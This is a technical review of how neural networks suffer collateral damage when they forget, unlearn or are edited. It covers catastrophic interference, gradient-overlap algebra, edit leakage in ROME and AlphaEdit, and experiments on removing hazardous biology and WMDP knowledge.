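McCloskey and Cohen's network learned addition without trouble when all the problems came in random order. They then taught the problems in blocks, which they thought was closer to how children learn. They trained the network on the ones facts, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, then on the twos facts, such as 2 + 5, with no more practice on the ones. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that one pass through the twos cut the score on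 the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second pass cut it to 30%. French's review of the field's first decade, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), reports that the score fell further, to 1% within ten learning trials and to zero by the fifteenth.

Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and saw the same collapse. On average over five runs, it solved all 16 ones problems before training on the twos, 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five passes.

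People forget much more slowly than neural networks do. In Barnes and Underwood (1959), volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the first list gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen gave a similar task lost it abruptly. O'Reilly and McClelland later plotted the two results side by side and added that a higher learning rate makes the interference worse.

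Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the problem in a different task, in which networks learned items one after another and then had to tell them apart from items they had never seen. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and further learning sometimes made them worse at telling old from new.

Some of the lost knowledge was still in the weights. In another experiment, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on the ones and then the twos, after which it got 12.5% of the ones right. Three passes of retraining raised this to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%. The network also relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were no harder. According to French's review, later researchers found deeper forgetting in other cases, so quick recovery is not guaranteed. Still, a low score on a neighbour after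 unlearning does not prove that the model has permanently lost that knowledge.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also thought that strict blocks exaggerated the problem, because school arithmetic mixes old problems with new ones. Unlearning often uses strict blocks, at least for knowledge outside the retain set. The model learned that knowledge in its original training and is not trained on it again while unlearning changes the weights.

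### Overlapping representations

French traced the forgetting to overlap between the network's internal representations. If two problems activate the same hidden units, adjusting the connections from those units for one problem also changes the answer to the other. The same overlap lets a network apply what it learned from one example to a similar one, so French's review attributes both generalization and forgetting to the single set of shared weights. As evidence, he could point to a training method that reduced both overlap and forgetting by concentrating activity in a few units.

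Hetherington and Seidenberg studied a larger network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words from their spelling, including TINT. They then trained it 20 times on PINT, which looks almost the same but has a different vowel sound. This raised its error on TINT, but two more trials on TINT brought the error below its original level.

Training on PINT disrupted TINT because the two words are spelled alike but pronounced differently. Training on MINT, which rhymes with TINT, would probably have done little harm, although its spelling overlaps just as much. Overlap makes interference possible but does not cause it by itself. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, makes the general point that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error.

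### Why earlier training can protect a network

The early networks had been trained on only a few dozen facts. When McRae and Hetherington (1993) first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, then taught it new items from the same domain in sequence, the catastrophic interference disappeared.

There are two quite different explanations for this. French's review suggests that the sample teaches the network the regularities of the domain, so new items look much like old ones, call for similar answers, and require little change to learn. Hetherington's explanation, in the workshop summary, is that prior knowledge makes the network's representations of new items overlap less than they would in an untrained network.

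Earlier training also reduces forgetting in modern networks. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained image and language networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch. Another version of the abstract, titled *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, adds that this resistance grew with the size of both the model and its pretraining data.

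Yet every language model in the unlearning experiments had been through extensive pretraining, and RMU still reduced Zephyr-7B's performance in introductory virology to the level of guessing. French's explanation can account for this. Pretraining protects a network when the new material fits what it has already learned, but unlearning trains it to produce outputs that contradict what it has learned. If pretraining worked mainly by separating representations, it should protect neighbouring knowledge whatever the new targets are. The virology result therefore supports French's explanation, but only weakly, since no one has compared training that fits earlier learning with training that contradicts it, using the same model and matched material. The comparison with unlearning is an inference that does not appear in any of these papers.

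### What one training step does to another item

The effect of a small training step follows from calculus. Let $L_f(\theta)$ be the loss on an item to forget and $L_q(\theta)$ the loss on some other item, both for a model with weights $\theta$. Write $g_f$ and $g_q$ for their gradients. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_f$. Expanding the other item's loss around the old weights gives

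$$L_q(\theta + \eta g_f) = L_q(\theta) + \eta\, g_q \cdot g_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_f^\top H_q\, g_f + \dots$$

Here $H_q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_q$, which describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. For a small enough step, the terms in $\eta^2$ and beyond hardly matter, which leaves

$$\Delta L_q \approx \eta\, g_q \cdot g_f.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and a forget gradient of $(2, 1)$. An item with gradient $(1, 1)$ has an inner product of 3 with the forget gradient, so a step of size 0.01 raises that item's loss by about 0.03. An item with gradient $(1, -2)$ has an inner product of zero, so its loss stays about the same. An item with gradient $(-1, 1)$ has an inner product of $-1$, so its loss falls slightly.

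Ordinary training on the forget item would subtract $\eta g_f$ from the weights, which reverses the sign of these effects. To first order, if a training step on the forget item would improve performance on another item, an ascent step reduces it by the same amount.

The rule also shows where representations come in. Consider one weight matrix $W$ that turns an incoming vector $h$ into $Wh$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which shows how the output would have to move to change the loss. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\delta h^\top$, and for two items, taking one token from each,

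$$g_q \cdot g_f = (h_q \cdot h_f)\,(\delta_q \cdot \delta_f).$$

The first factor is the overlap between the two representations. The second is the overlap between the two error signals, which is large only if both errors are large and point in similar directions. If either factor is zero, the step does no first-order damage through that matrix. French's remark about high overlap and large output error fits this formula, although the workshop summary does not include the derivation.

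The second factor may help explain why questions of the same form lost the most in Chang and Lee's test on famous people. Two questions about dates of birth both have dates as answers, so their error signals may align more closely than those of two questions about the same profession. Chang and Lee did not measure the inner products of the gradients, so this explanation is a guess.

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) apply the same expansion to logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They corrected an answer that Google's language model FLAN-T5 gave to a multiple-choice question about public relations. The corrected model then wrongly judged that two questions about losing weight fast were not duplicates.

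On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which made no difference because neither word was a likely answer. On the weight-loss question, it lowered the same two logits by 0.26 and 0.40, about a tenth as much. That was enough to flip the answer because the two words were almost tied, and "duplicates" went from 0.07 ahead of "not" to 0.07 behind. The same change would not have flipped an answer that the model held with a wide margin.

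For a model with a single output, the expansion gives the share of the change that carries over from the corrected item to the other one as the inner product of their gradients divided by the squared length of the corrected item's gradient. Real models have tens of thousands of outputs per token, so the share becomes a very large matrix. Jin and Ren replaced it with a much smaller learned measure of similarity, which worked reasonably well on the BART0 model but failed on FLAN-T5. The failure suggests that one simple similarity score may miss much of the transfer, though it does not refute the expansion.

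The rule holds only for small steps. French's review describes a network's loss surface as having "weight cliffs", places where a small change to the weights ruins what the network had learned. Kolen and Pollack (1990) showed that tiny changes to the starting weights of a nine-weight network greatly changed how long it took to learn. Unlearning usually takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way, so an item with an inner product of zero at the start can still lose accuracy by the end.

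### How damage grows with overlap under gradient ascent

To follow the damage over many steps, Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The model predicts a number by taking the inner product of an item's vector $x$ with the weights. Each true answer includes random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. They train the model on all the data, then run gradient ascent on the squared error of one item, $x_f$. Their reference model is retrained without that item.

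Let $r_f$ be the model's error on the deleted item and $r_q$ its error on a retained item $x_q$. If both vectors have length 1, one ascent step changes the errors as follows:

$$r_f \rightarrow (1 + 2\eta)\, r_f, \qquad r_q \rightarrow r_q + 2\eta\,(x_q \cdot x_f)\, r_f.$$

The error on the deleted item grows by the same factor at every step, like compound interest. The retained item picks up part of each increase, in proportion to its overlap with the deleted one. Adding up $T$ steps gives

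$$r_q(T) = r_q(0) + (x_q \cdot x_f)\left[(1 + 2\eta)^T - 1\right] r_f(0).$$

Dolgova and Stich square this error, average it over the noise and subtract the error of the retrained model. With a large training set, the excess is approximately

$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2 \left[(1 + 2\eta)^T - 1\right]^2 \sigma^2.$$

For unit vectors, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. If a close neighbour has a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted item and a more distant one has a cosine of 0.3, their squared cosines are 0.81 and 0.09, so the close neighbour has nine times as much excess error however long the ascent runs. With $\eta = 0.05$, the excess after 10 steps is about $2.1\sigma^2$ for the close neighbour and $0.23\sigma^2$ for the distant one. After 20 steps, it is about $27\sigma^2$ and $3\sigma^2$.

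The first-order rule would give a ratio of three to one for items with equally large errors, because the change it predicts is proportional to the overlap, not its square. The regression gives a different ratio because its errors come from noise. The retained and deleted items' errors are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the first-order gains and losses cancel on average and the squared term remains. In a language model, errors on related texts may well have something in common, so these gains and losses may not cancel. The exact ratio of nine to one is therefore specific to the regression, but the broader prediction that damage rises with overlap is more likely to carry over.

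The formula may also explain why some methods do damage at every distance. After 20 steps in the example above, even an item with a cosine of only 0.1 has an excess error of about $0.33\sigma^2$, more than the item at 0.3 had after 10 steps. A long or aggressive run can therefore damage even items with small overlaps. This may be why GradDiff does damage at every distance in RippleBench, but it also trains on a retain set, which the formula leaves out.

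### What training on the retain set leaves behind

Developers usually rely on the retain set to repair such damage. Dolgova and Stich examine how much it can repair under a different method, random labelling, which trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. They do not prove their result for gradient ascent.

The model in this case is a logistic regression, which takes the inner product of the weights with an item's vector as its logit and turns that into the probability of one of two answers. They assume that it has enough weights to fit every training item exactly. If training combines random labels on the forget set with correct labels on all the retained data, the final model agrees with the retrained model on every retained training item. On a new item, however, it can still be wrong. Write the new item as a sum of retained items and forget items:

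$$x_q = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{retain}} a_i x_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{forget}} b_j x_j.$$

The retrained model's logit for $x_q$ is the sum of the contributions from both parts. Random labelling pushes the logit of every forget item to zero (a probability of 50%), so the second part contributes nothing. The unlearned model's logit therefore differs from the retrained model's by exactly that missing contribution.

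For example, suppose a model has two weights and the retained item, $(1, 0)$, has a logit of 2. A model retrained on that item alone, with the smallest weights that fit, has weights $(2, 0)$. If the deleted item is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the unlearned model needs weights of $(2, -1.5)$ to give the retained item a logit of 2 and the deleted item a logit of zero. For a new item at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the retrained model's logit is 1.6, a probability of 83%, while the unlearned model's is 0.7, or 67%. A test on the retain set would not detect this damage, because both models give the retained item a logit of 2.

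The loss in this example arises because retraining and random labelling give the deleted item different logits. The retrained model gives it a logit of 1.2, even though the item was not in its training data, because it resembles the retained one. Random labelling forces the logit to zero. If the deleted item had been $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with the retained item, the retrained model would also have given it a logit of zero, so the two models would have been identical and there would have been no damage. Dolgova and Stich call this disagreement over the deleted item's logit "target mismatch" and regard it as a key cause of damage near the forget set.

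For hazardous knowledge, the result suggests that a developer should not judge the damage by the retain set. A model can match its reference on every text in that set and still fail on a new question that lies partly in the forget directions. This inference goes beyond the theory, because the proofs assume fixed vectors, while a language model learns its own representations and they shift during unlearning.

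### Damage near the forget set in image classifiers

Dolgova and Stich also tested their prediction on networks that classify images. In the first test, they made a network forget the digit 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy relative to a retrained network, whether the forgetting method was gradient ascent or random labels. This comparison covers only nine digits, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of the curve.

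The second test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers deleted half of the training photographs of couches and kept the rest. They then compared the altered networks with one retrained without the deleted photographs. These are some of their results, as the percentage of photographs classified correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Method | All kept training images | All test images | Kept couches | Test couches | Deleted couches |
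|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 99.9 | 72.1 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 70.8 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered the network's score by only 2.5 points on the test images as a whole, but by 19 points on test images of couches and 33 points on the couch photographs it was supposed to keep. The network then scored slightly worse on the kept couches than on the deleted ones. In effect, gradient ascent had made the network worse at recognizing couches in general instead of removing only the influence of the deleted photographs. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images, looked almost perfect on the overall scores but lost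 25 points on the kept couches.

The results with random labels fit the theory less well. The network lost about 4 points on the test images overall but none on test couches, where the theory would lead us to expect the largest loss. It did lose more on kept couches than on kept images overall. When Dolgova and Stich grouped images by similarity to the deleted ones, the results differed most from retraining for highly similar images, in both the kept and the test sets.

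The last row of the table shows their own remedy, which trains a small second network, the teacher, on the 1,000 kept images most similar to the deleted ones. The teacher's predictions become the new targets for the deleted images. These targets are closer to what a retrained network would predict, so they should conflict less with nearby knowledge. Accuracy on test couches was 37.6% when the teacher's images were chosen at random, 43.0% when they were the most similar images, and 49.6% for the retrained network. This supports the idea that mismatched targets cause some of the damage, though even the best teacher left a loss of about 7 points on test couches.

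A network retrained without the deleted couches still classified 47% of them correctly, because it had learned from other couches. For dangerous knowledge, a developer may want the model to know less than a retrained one, so the remedy would need to change.

### How much of a single edit leaks to another fact

The algebra for a single edit is even simpler, because the whole change happens in one step. In ROME's lookup table, a weight matrix $W$ returns the vector $Wk$ for a key $k$. To make the key $k_e$ return a new vector $v_e$, it replaces $W$ with

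$$W' = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,k_e^\top C^{-1}}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}.$$

The matrix $C$, the sum of $kk^\top$ over a sample of keys, measures how strongly other keys use each direction. When $W'$ multiplies $k_e$, the fraction reduces to $v_e - Wk_e$, so the edited key returns $v_e$ as intended. The difference between $W$ and $W'$ has rank one, so the edit can change outputs only along the direction of $v_e - Wk_e$.

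To see what happens to some other fact, multiply by its key $k_j$ instead:

$$W'k_j - Wk_j = p\,(v_e - Wk_e), \qquad p = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}.$$

According to the derivation in *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an edit to one fact also adds the same change, scaled by $p$, to the other fact's vector. That vector stays unchanged only if $p$ is zero.

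If other keys use all directions equally and the keys have length 1, then $p$ is the cosine between the two keys. A key with a cosine of 0.9 to the edited one gets 90% of the change, and a key with a cosine of 0.3 gets 30%. The squared disturbance is therefore nine times as large for the first key as for the second, as it was for gradient ascent.

The cosine can mislead because real keys are much more active along some directions than others. Suppose that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that other keys are much more active along the first direction than the second. The edited key is $(1, 1)$. Two other keys, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, have the same cosine with it, 0.71, but 20% of the edit leaks to $(1, 0)$ and 80% leaks to $(0, 1)$. ROME puts most of the change in the direction where other keys are less active, which keeps the average damage low but does more damage to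 any fact whose key lies along that direction.

Leakage can also be asymmetric. Editing $(1, 1)$ changes the output for $(1, 0)$ by 20% of the edit, whereas editing $(1, 0)$ changes the output for $(1, 1)$ by 100% of it. A symmetric measure of closeness, such as distance in a list of topics, cannot capture this. Hu and colleagues measure overlap after rescaling the keys by $C^{-1/2}$, which evens out how much the keys use each direction. The share $p$ is then the inner product of the two rescaled keys divided by the squared length of the rescaled edited key.

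The leaks from multiple edits add together. If 50 edits each leak 2% into an untouched fact in the same direction, that fact moves as far as if it had been edited directly. Leaks in different directions partly cancel. Hu and colleagues argue that the interference accumulates until the model fails. This matches the gradual loss that Gupta and colleagues saw with ROME, but it explains less well the sudden collapse at the end, which Gupta and colleagues traced to single edits.

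### Why similarity can help learning and hurt unlearning

So far, more overlap has meant more damage, but the relationship is more complicated in ordinary sequential learning, because learning one task can improve performance on a similar one. In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues reported that forgetting was often worst when two tasks were moderately similar, and Lee, Goldt and Saxe found a similar pattern.

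A linear model with two items can produce both patterns. Both items have vectors of length 1, with a cosine of $s$ between them, and the correct output for both is 1. Suppose the model has learned only the first item, so its weights equal that item's vector. Its output for the second item is then $s$, which is too low by $1 - s$. The smallest change to the weights that fixes this adds $1 - s$ times the second item's vector, which shifts the output for the first item by $s(1 - s)$, the overlap times the error being corrected. This shift is zero when the items have nothing in common ($s = 0$) or are identical ($s = 1$), and it is largest halfway between ($s = 1/2$).

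For unlearning, start with a model that answers 1 to both items and force its answer to the second down to zero. The error to be corrected is now 1 whatever the similarity, because the developer has chosen a target that contradicts what the model knows. The output for the first item shifts by $s$. The squared errors that result on the first item are:

| Cosine between the items | After learning the second item | After unlearning the second item |
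|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

This model is only an illustration and is not taken from the papers above. The 2021 results concern trained networks and whole tasks, where similarity has more than one meaning. But the model shows why findings about forgetting in sequential learning may not transfer to unlearning. A very similar item needs almost no correction in sequential learning, but in unlearning it needs as much as any other item.

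Dolgova and Stich describe gradient ascent as reversing the training signal of the forget set. If so, the structure that two subjects share, which helps a model learn one after the other, also makes removing one likely to damage the other. This is an inference from the sign change in the first-order rule, since neither Dolgova and Stich nor the studies of sequential learning draw the comparison.

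According to French's review, catastrophic forgetting is most likely when new inputs closely resemble old ones but require quite different outputs. PINT and TINT were such a pair. Unlearning deliberately creates the same situation, because the developer wants the model to treat a text on a dangerous virus differently from a similar text on a harmless one.

The same reasoning should apply to RMU, even though it does not use gradient ascent, because its random target requires a large correction even when the dangerous text closely resembles harmless text. ELM mainly changes the probabilities of expert words, so it should make smaller corrections to the ordinary language around them and do less damage to nearby topics. Researchers could test this by comparing the size of each method's corrections with the damage it does to the same nearby topics, at equal levels of removal.

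## Does representational overlap cause the damage in language models?

The algebra of gradients predicts that damage grows with overlap, but most measurements so far show only a correlation. Texts that overlap with the forget set also tend to share its vocabulary, question formats and some of its facts, and any of these might cause the damage. To show that overlap is a cause, an experimenter has to change the overlap and see whether the damage changes too. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) note in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* that unlearning involves data, an algorithm and a model, and that earlier work on overlap varied only the data or the algorithm.

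### Varying the data

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured overlap in image classifiers with an entanglement score. Write $\phi_i$ for the vector that the network computes for image $i$ just before its last layer. Let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ be the mean vectors of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ the mean over all the training data. The score is

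$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_F - \mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The score divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them. For two sets of equal size on a line, each with a variance of 1, the score is 2 if their means are 2 apart. If their means are 0.2 apart, the sets almost coincide and the score is 200.

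Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from the overall mean and made each forget set from 3,000 neighbouring images in a different part of the list. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the forget sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning algorithm they tried did worse on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap one, and methods that train the network on wrong labels did especially badly. The researchers suspect that forcing a wrong label onto one image also pulls its close neighbours towards that label.

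This result has two weaknesses as evidence about damage. First, Zhao and colleagues' measure of success multiplies scores for how closely the altered network matches a retrained one on the forget, retain and test images, so a low value can come from poor forgetting as well as from damage. Second, images at different distances from the mean may differ in more than overlap. Some are probably more unusual and so may be memorized more heavily, and they found that unlearning was harder for most algorithms when the network had memorized the forget set more heavily.

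Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, ran a more controlled test on language models. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights on facts about invented people and varied only how the training text presented those facts. One version gave each fact its own short text. The other combined many facts about a person in one paragraph, and they then tried to remove only one or a few facts from each paragraph. To remove facts, they either used gradient ascent or subtracted the weight change of a copy fine-tuned on the forget set.

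They scored each run by the trade-off between forgetting and retention as unlearning grew stronger. A score of 0.5 means the model loses the target facts and the other facts at the same rate. When each fact had its own text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When facts shared paragraphs, nearly all scores were close to 0.5, so the methods could hardly remove one fact without the rest. The exception was gradient ascent on Llama2-7B with TOFU's invented authors. Removing whole paragraphs worked better, and so did giving each fact its own sentence within a paragraph.

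Since the facts were the same in both versions, their content cannot explain the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such paragraphs ties all of a person's facts to its representation of the name, but their scores measure what the models could still answer, not how much their representations overlap. The training text also affected how strongly the models learned each fact. Giving the target facts in three wordings made unlearning harder, while doing the same for the other facts made it easier. The result is still a warning for the removal of hazardous knowledge, because a research paper on a virus may well mix dangerous and harmless facts in the same paragraph.

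*Confess What You Know* (2026) measures the overlap between gradients directly. In one experiment, the forget set mixed texts that the model had memorized with texts it had never seen. During gradient ascent, the unseen texts' gradient had a much larger inner product with the retain set's gradient than the memorized texts' gradient did. By the first-order rule, the unseen texts therefore caused most of the damage to the retain set. According to the paper, the model has no specific memory of an unseen text to remove, so the update affects more general knowledge. If so, developers could reduce damage by leaving texts the model doesn't know out of the forget set.

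### Removing shared directions from the update

If overlap causes damage, removing the overlapping part of each update should reduce the damage. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a small update as having no side effects if it leaves the loss on every retained text unchanged to first order. They prove that this holds exactly when the update is orthogonal to all the retained texts' gradients, with angles measured in a way that reflects the optimizer. Their method, GU, uses a small batch of retained texts to estimate the space those gradients span, then subtracts the part of the forget gradient that lies in it.

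Suppose the forget gradient is $(2, 1)$ and there is one retained gradient, $(1, 1)$. Projection removes the part of the forget gradient along the retained one, $(1.5, 1.5)$, and leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. A step in this direction does no first-order damage, but it raises the forget loss only a tenth as much as a step along the full gradient would. With one retained gradient, the share of this increase that survives projection is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the ordinary angle between the two gradients. Zhou and colleagues say that projection does not weaken forgetting because the step still points in a direction that forgets, but little of the step is left when the gradients overlap heavily.

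On TOFU the method often worked well. When Llama-3.2-3B had to forget 5% of the authors, adding GU to SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, raised the model's score for reproducing text about the remaining authors from 0.61 to 0.80. The same score for the removed authors fell from 0.25 to 0.11. With ordinary NPO in the same setting, both scores got slightly worse. The gains were smaller for hazardous knowledge. These are Zephyr-7B's scores in percent after unlearning on WMDP's computer security part, where the original model scored 44.5 on WMDP and 58.5 on MMLU:

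| Method | WMDP, without GU | WMDP, with GU | MMLU, without GU | MMLU, with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 24.2 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| NPO | 34.6 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.6 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 55.0 |

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a variant of GradDiff that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. Without GU, WGA left the model guessing on both exams, so it had destroyed general ability along with security knowledge. With GU, the model regained most of both. Only with GradDiff did GU raise the MMLU score by more than a point without weakening the forgetting.

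AlphaEdit applies the same idea to model editing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use, which they call the null space. A matrix $P$ projects every edit onto those directions. For a single first edit, their solution changes the output for another key $k_j$ by

$$\frac{k_e^\top P k_j}{1 + k_e^\top P k_e}\,(v_e - Wk_e).$$

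If $k_j$ is one of the protected keys, then $Pk_j$ is approximately zero and the edit barely affects that fact. But the edit can use only the part of its own key that lies in the null space, so it would fail completely if its key lay wholly within the protected directions.

After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also inserted far more of the new facts, so its higher score didn't come from changing the model less. This is good evidence that the projection helps. But the model still lost about 22 points with AlphaEdit. The guarantee covers only directions used by the sampled facts, and a neighbour's key may have a component outside them.

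The protection also weakens after many edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same neighbour score after 2,000 edits, 69.0%, but found that performance declined after about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. They suggest that the edits may use up the free directions. Their GPT-J results are odd, though. The share of new facts successfully added was 99.8% at 2,000 edits, 48.3% at 5,000 and 97.8% at 10,000, and they could not rule out an evaluation error. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a different design.

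Both projections need a sample of knowledge to protect. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead look for general directions in the forget set itself. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only about 0.1 with updates for facts about salt or diamonds. This fits Chang and Lee's finding that questions of the same form are damaged together, although a cosine between updates predicts damage rather than measuring it.

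Sondej and Yang argue that most of such an update concerns general features, such as the meaning of "capital". Each weight update in a feed-forward module is the product of the module's incoming activations and the gradients at its output. CIR cleans both before multiplying them. With $m$ as the mean activation scaled to length 1 and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ as the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set, it computes

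$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{clean}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

It treats the gradients the same way and recalculates the directions after every pass through the forget set. The assumption is that what many of the texts have in common is general knowledge, and the rest is specific to each fact.

The paper's claim that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less than earlier methods is based on a ratio of stopping rules. The researchers stopped CIR when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the other methods a rise of 3% because none of them had lowered the WMDP score by more than one point at 0.1%. A comparison of layer settings is more useful because it isolates the effect of the cleaning step. With a 0.5% limit on the rise in loss, the researchers combined CIR with an existing method, circuit breakers, and tested how much computer security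 knowledge remained after an attempt to restore it. Adding CIR lowered that score by 4 to 14 points, depending on the layers, so removing common directions allowed more lasting removal at the same limit on general damage. Average loss on Wikipedia text could still hide damage to virology or other subjects closely related to the hazardous knowledge.

### Training models with different amounts of overlap

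An algorithm that removes shared directions changes the size and path of the updates as well as their overlap, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of overlap. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and changing the model. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, and all other articles formed the retain set.

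To vary the overlap, they used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a training method that its developers designed to concentrate a subject in chosen weights. In each of the model's 16 layers, the researchers reserved a small biology subnetwork, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Training then handled three groups of text differently:

- For biology articles, the whole model makes its predictions, but only the biology subnetwork learns from the errors. Training sets the gradients of all other weights to zero.
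- For a random 10% of other articles, training switches the biology subnetwork off, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without it.
- For the remaining 90%, training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

The six models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps and ordinary training before that. SGTM's developers delete the subnetwork after training to remove knowledge of the subject, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted to change only the overlap.

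They checked that the overlap had changed by taking 1,024 articles from each pair of subjects and averaging each article's last-layer vectors into one point. They then compared the resulting clouds of points using three measures, the first of which was the entanglement score. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, maps the clouds into a space where differences in shape also shift their averages, then measures the distance between those averages. The third, sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

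By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models formed two clusters. The retain and adjacent articles, which should ideally have stayed together, also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did.

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from each model with WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularization (WDR). WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in loss on the retain set at that point. These are the costs for the model trained without SGTM, as multiples of those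 for the models with the least overlap:

| Method | Cost on the retain set | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |
| WDR | about 1.3 times | same order, but ranges overlap |

This is the strongest evidence that overlap contributes to collateral damage, because neither the texts nor the unlearning methods can explain the differences. Under WGA, the models also form the same two clusters when grouped by damage as when grouped by overlap. The share of SGTM steps rose evenly across the models, so the damage followed the measured overlap more closely than it followed that share.

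WDR's weaker result makes sense if shared gradients cause much of the damage, since WDR never trains on the forget set. But WDR's error ranges overlap on the retain set, so even the smaller difference is uncertain. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as WDR, and a fourfold difference between two very small losses may not matter in practice. The model with 20% SGTM also did about as well as the ones with much less representational overlap.

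The unclear result for RMU on adjacent subjects matters more for hazardous knowledge, because the subjects closest to it are most at risk. Wybitul and colleagues think the losses were too small to rank. WGA did show a fourfold difference on adjacent subjects, which no method used in training, so overlap can matter for knowledge that the retain set doesn't protect.

The experiment has only two clusters, so it mostly compares high overlap with low overlap, and developers can't use it to predict how much damage to expect at a given score. It also used only one model at each level of SGTM. The researchers repeated each unlearning run five times, but these repeats don't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ. The models are nearly thirty times smaller than Zephyr-7B, and the removal target, all of biology, is much broader than the dangerous parts of virology.

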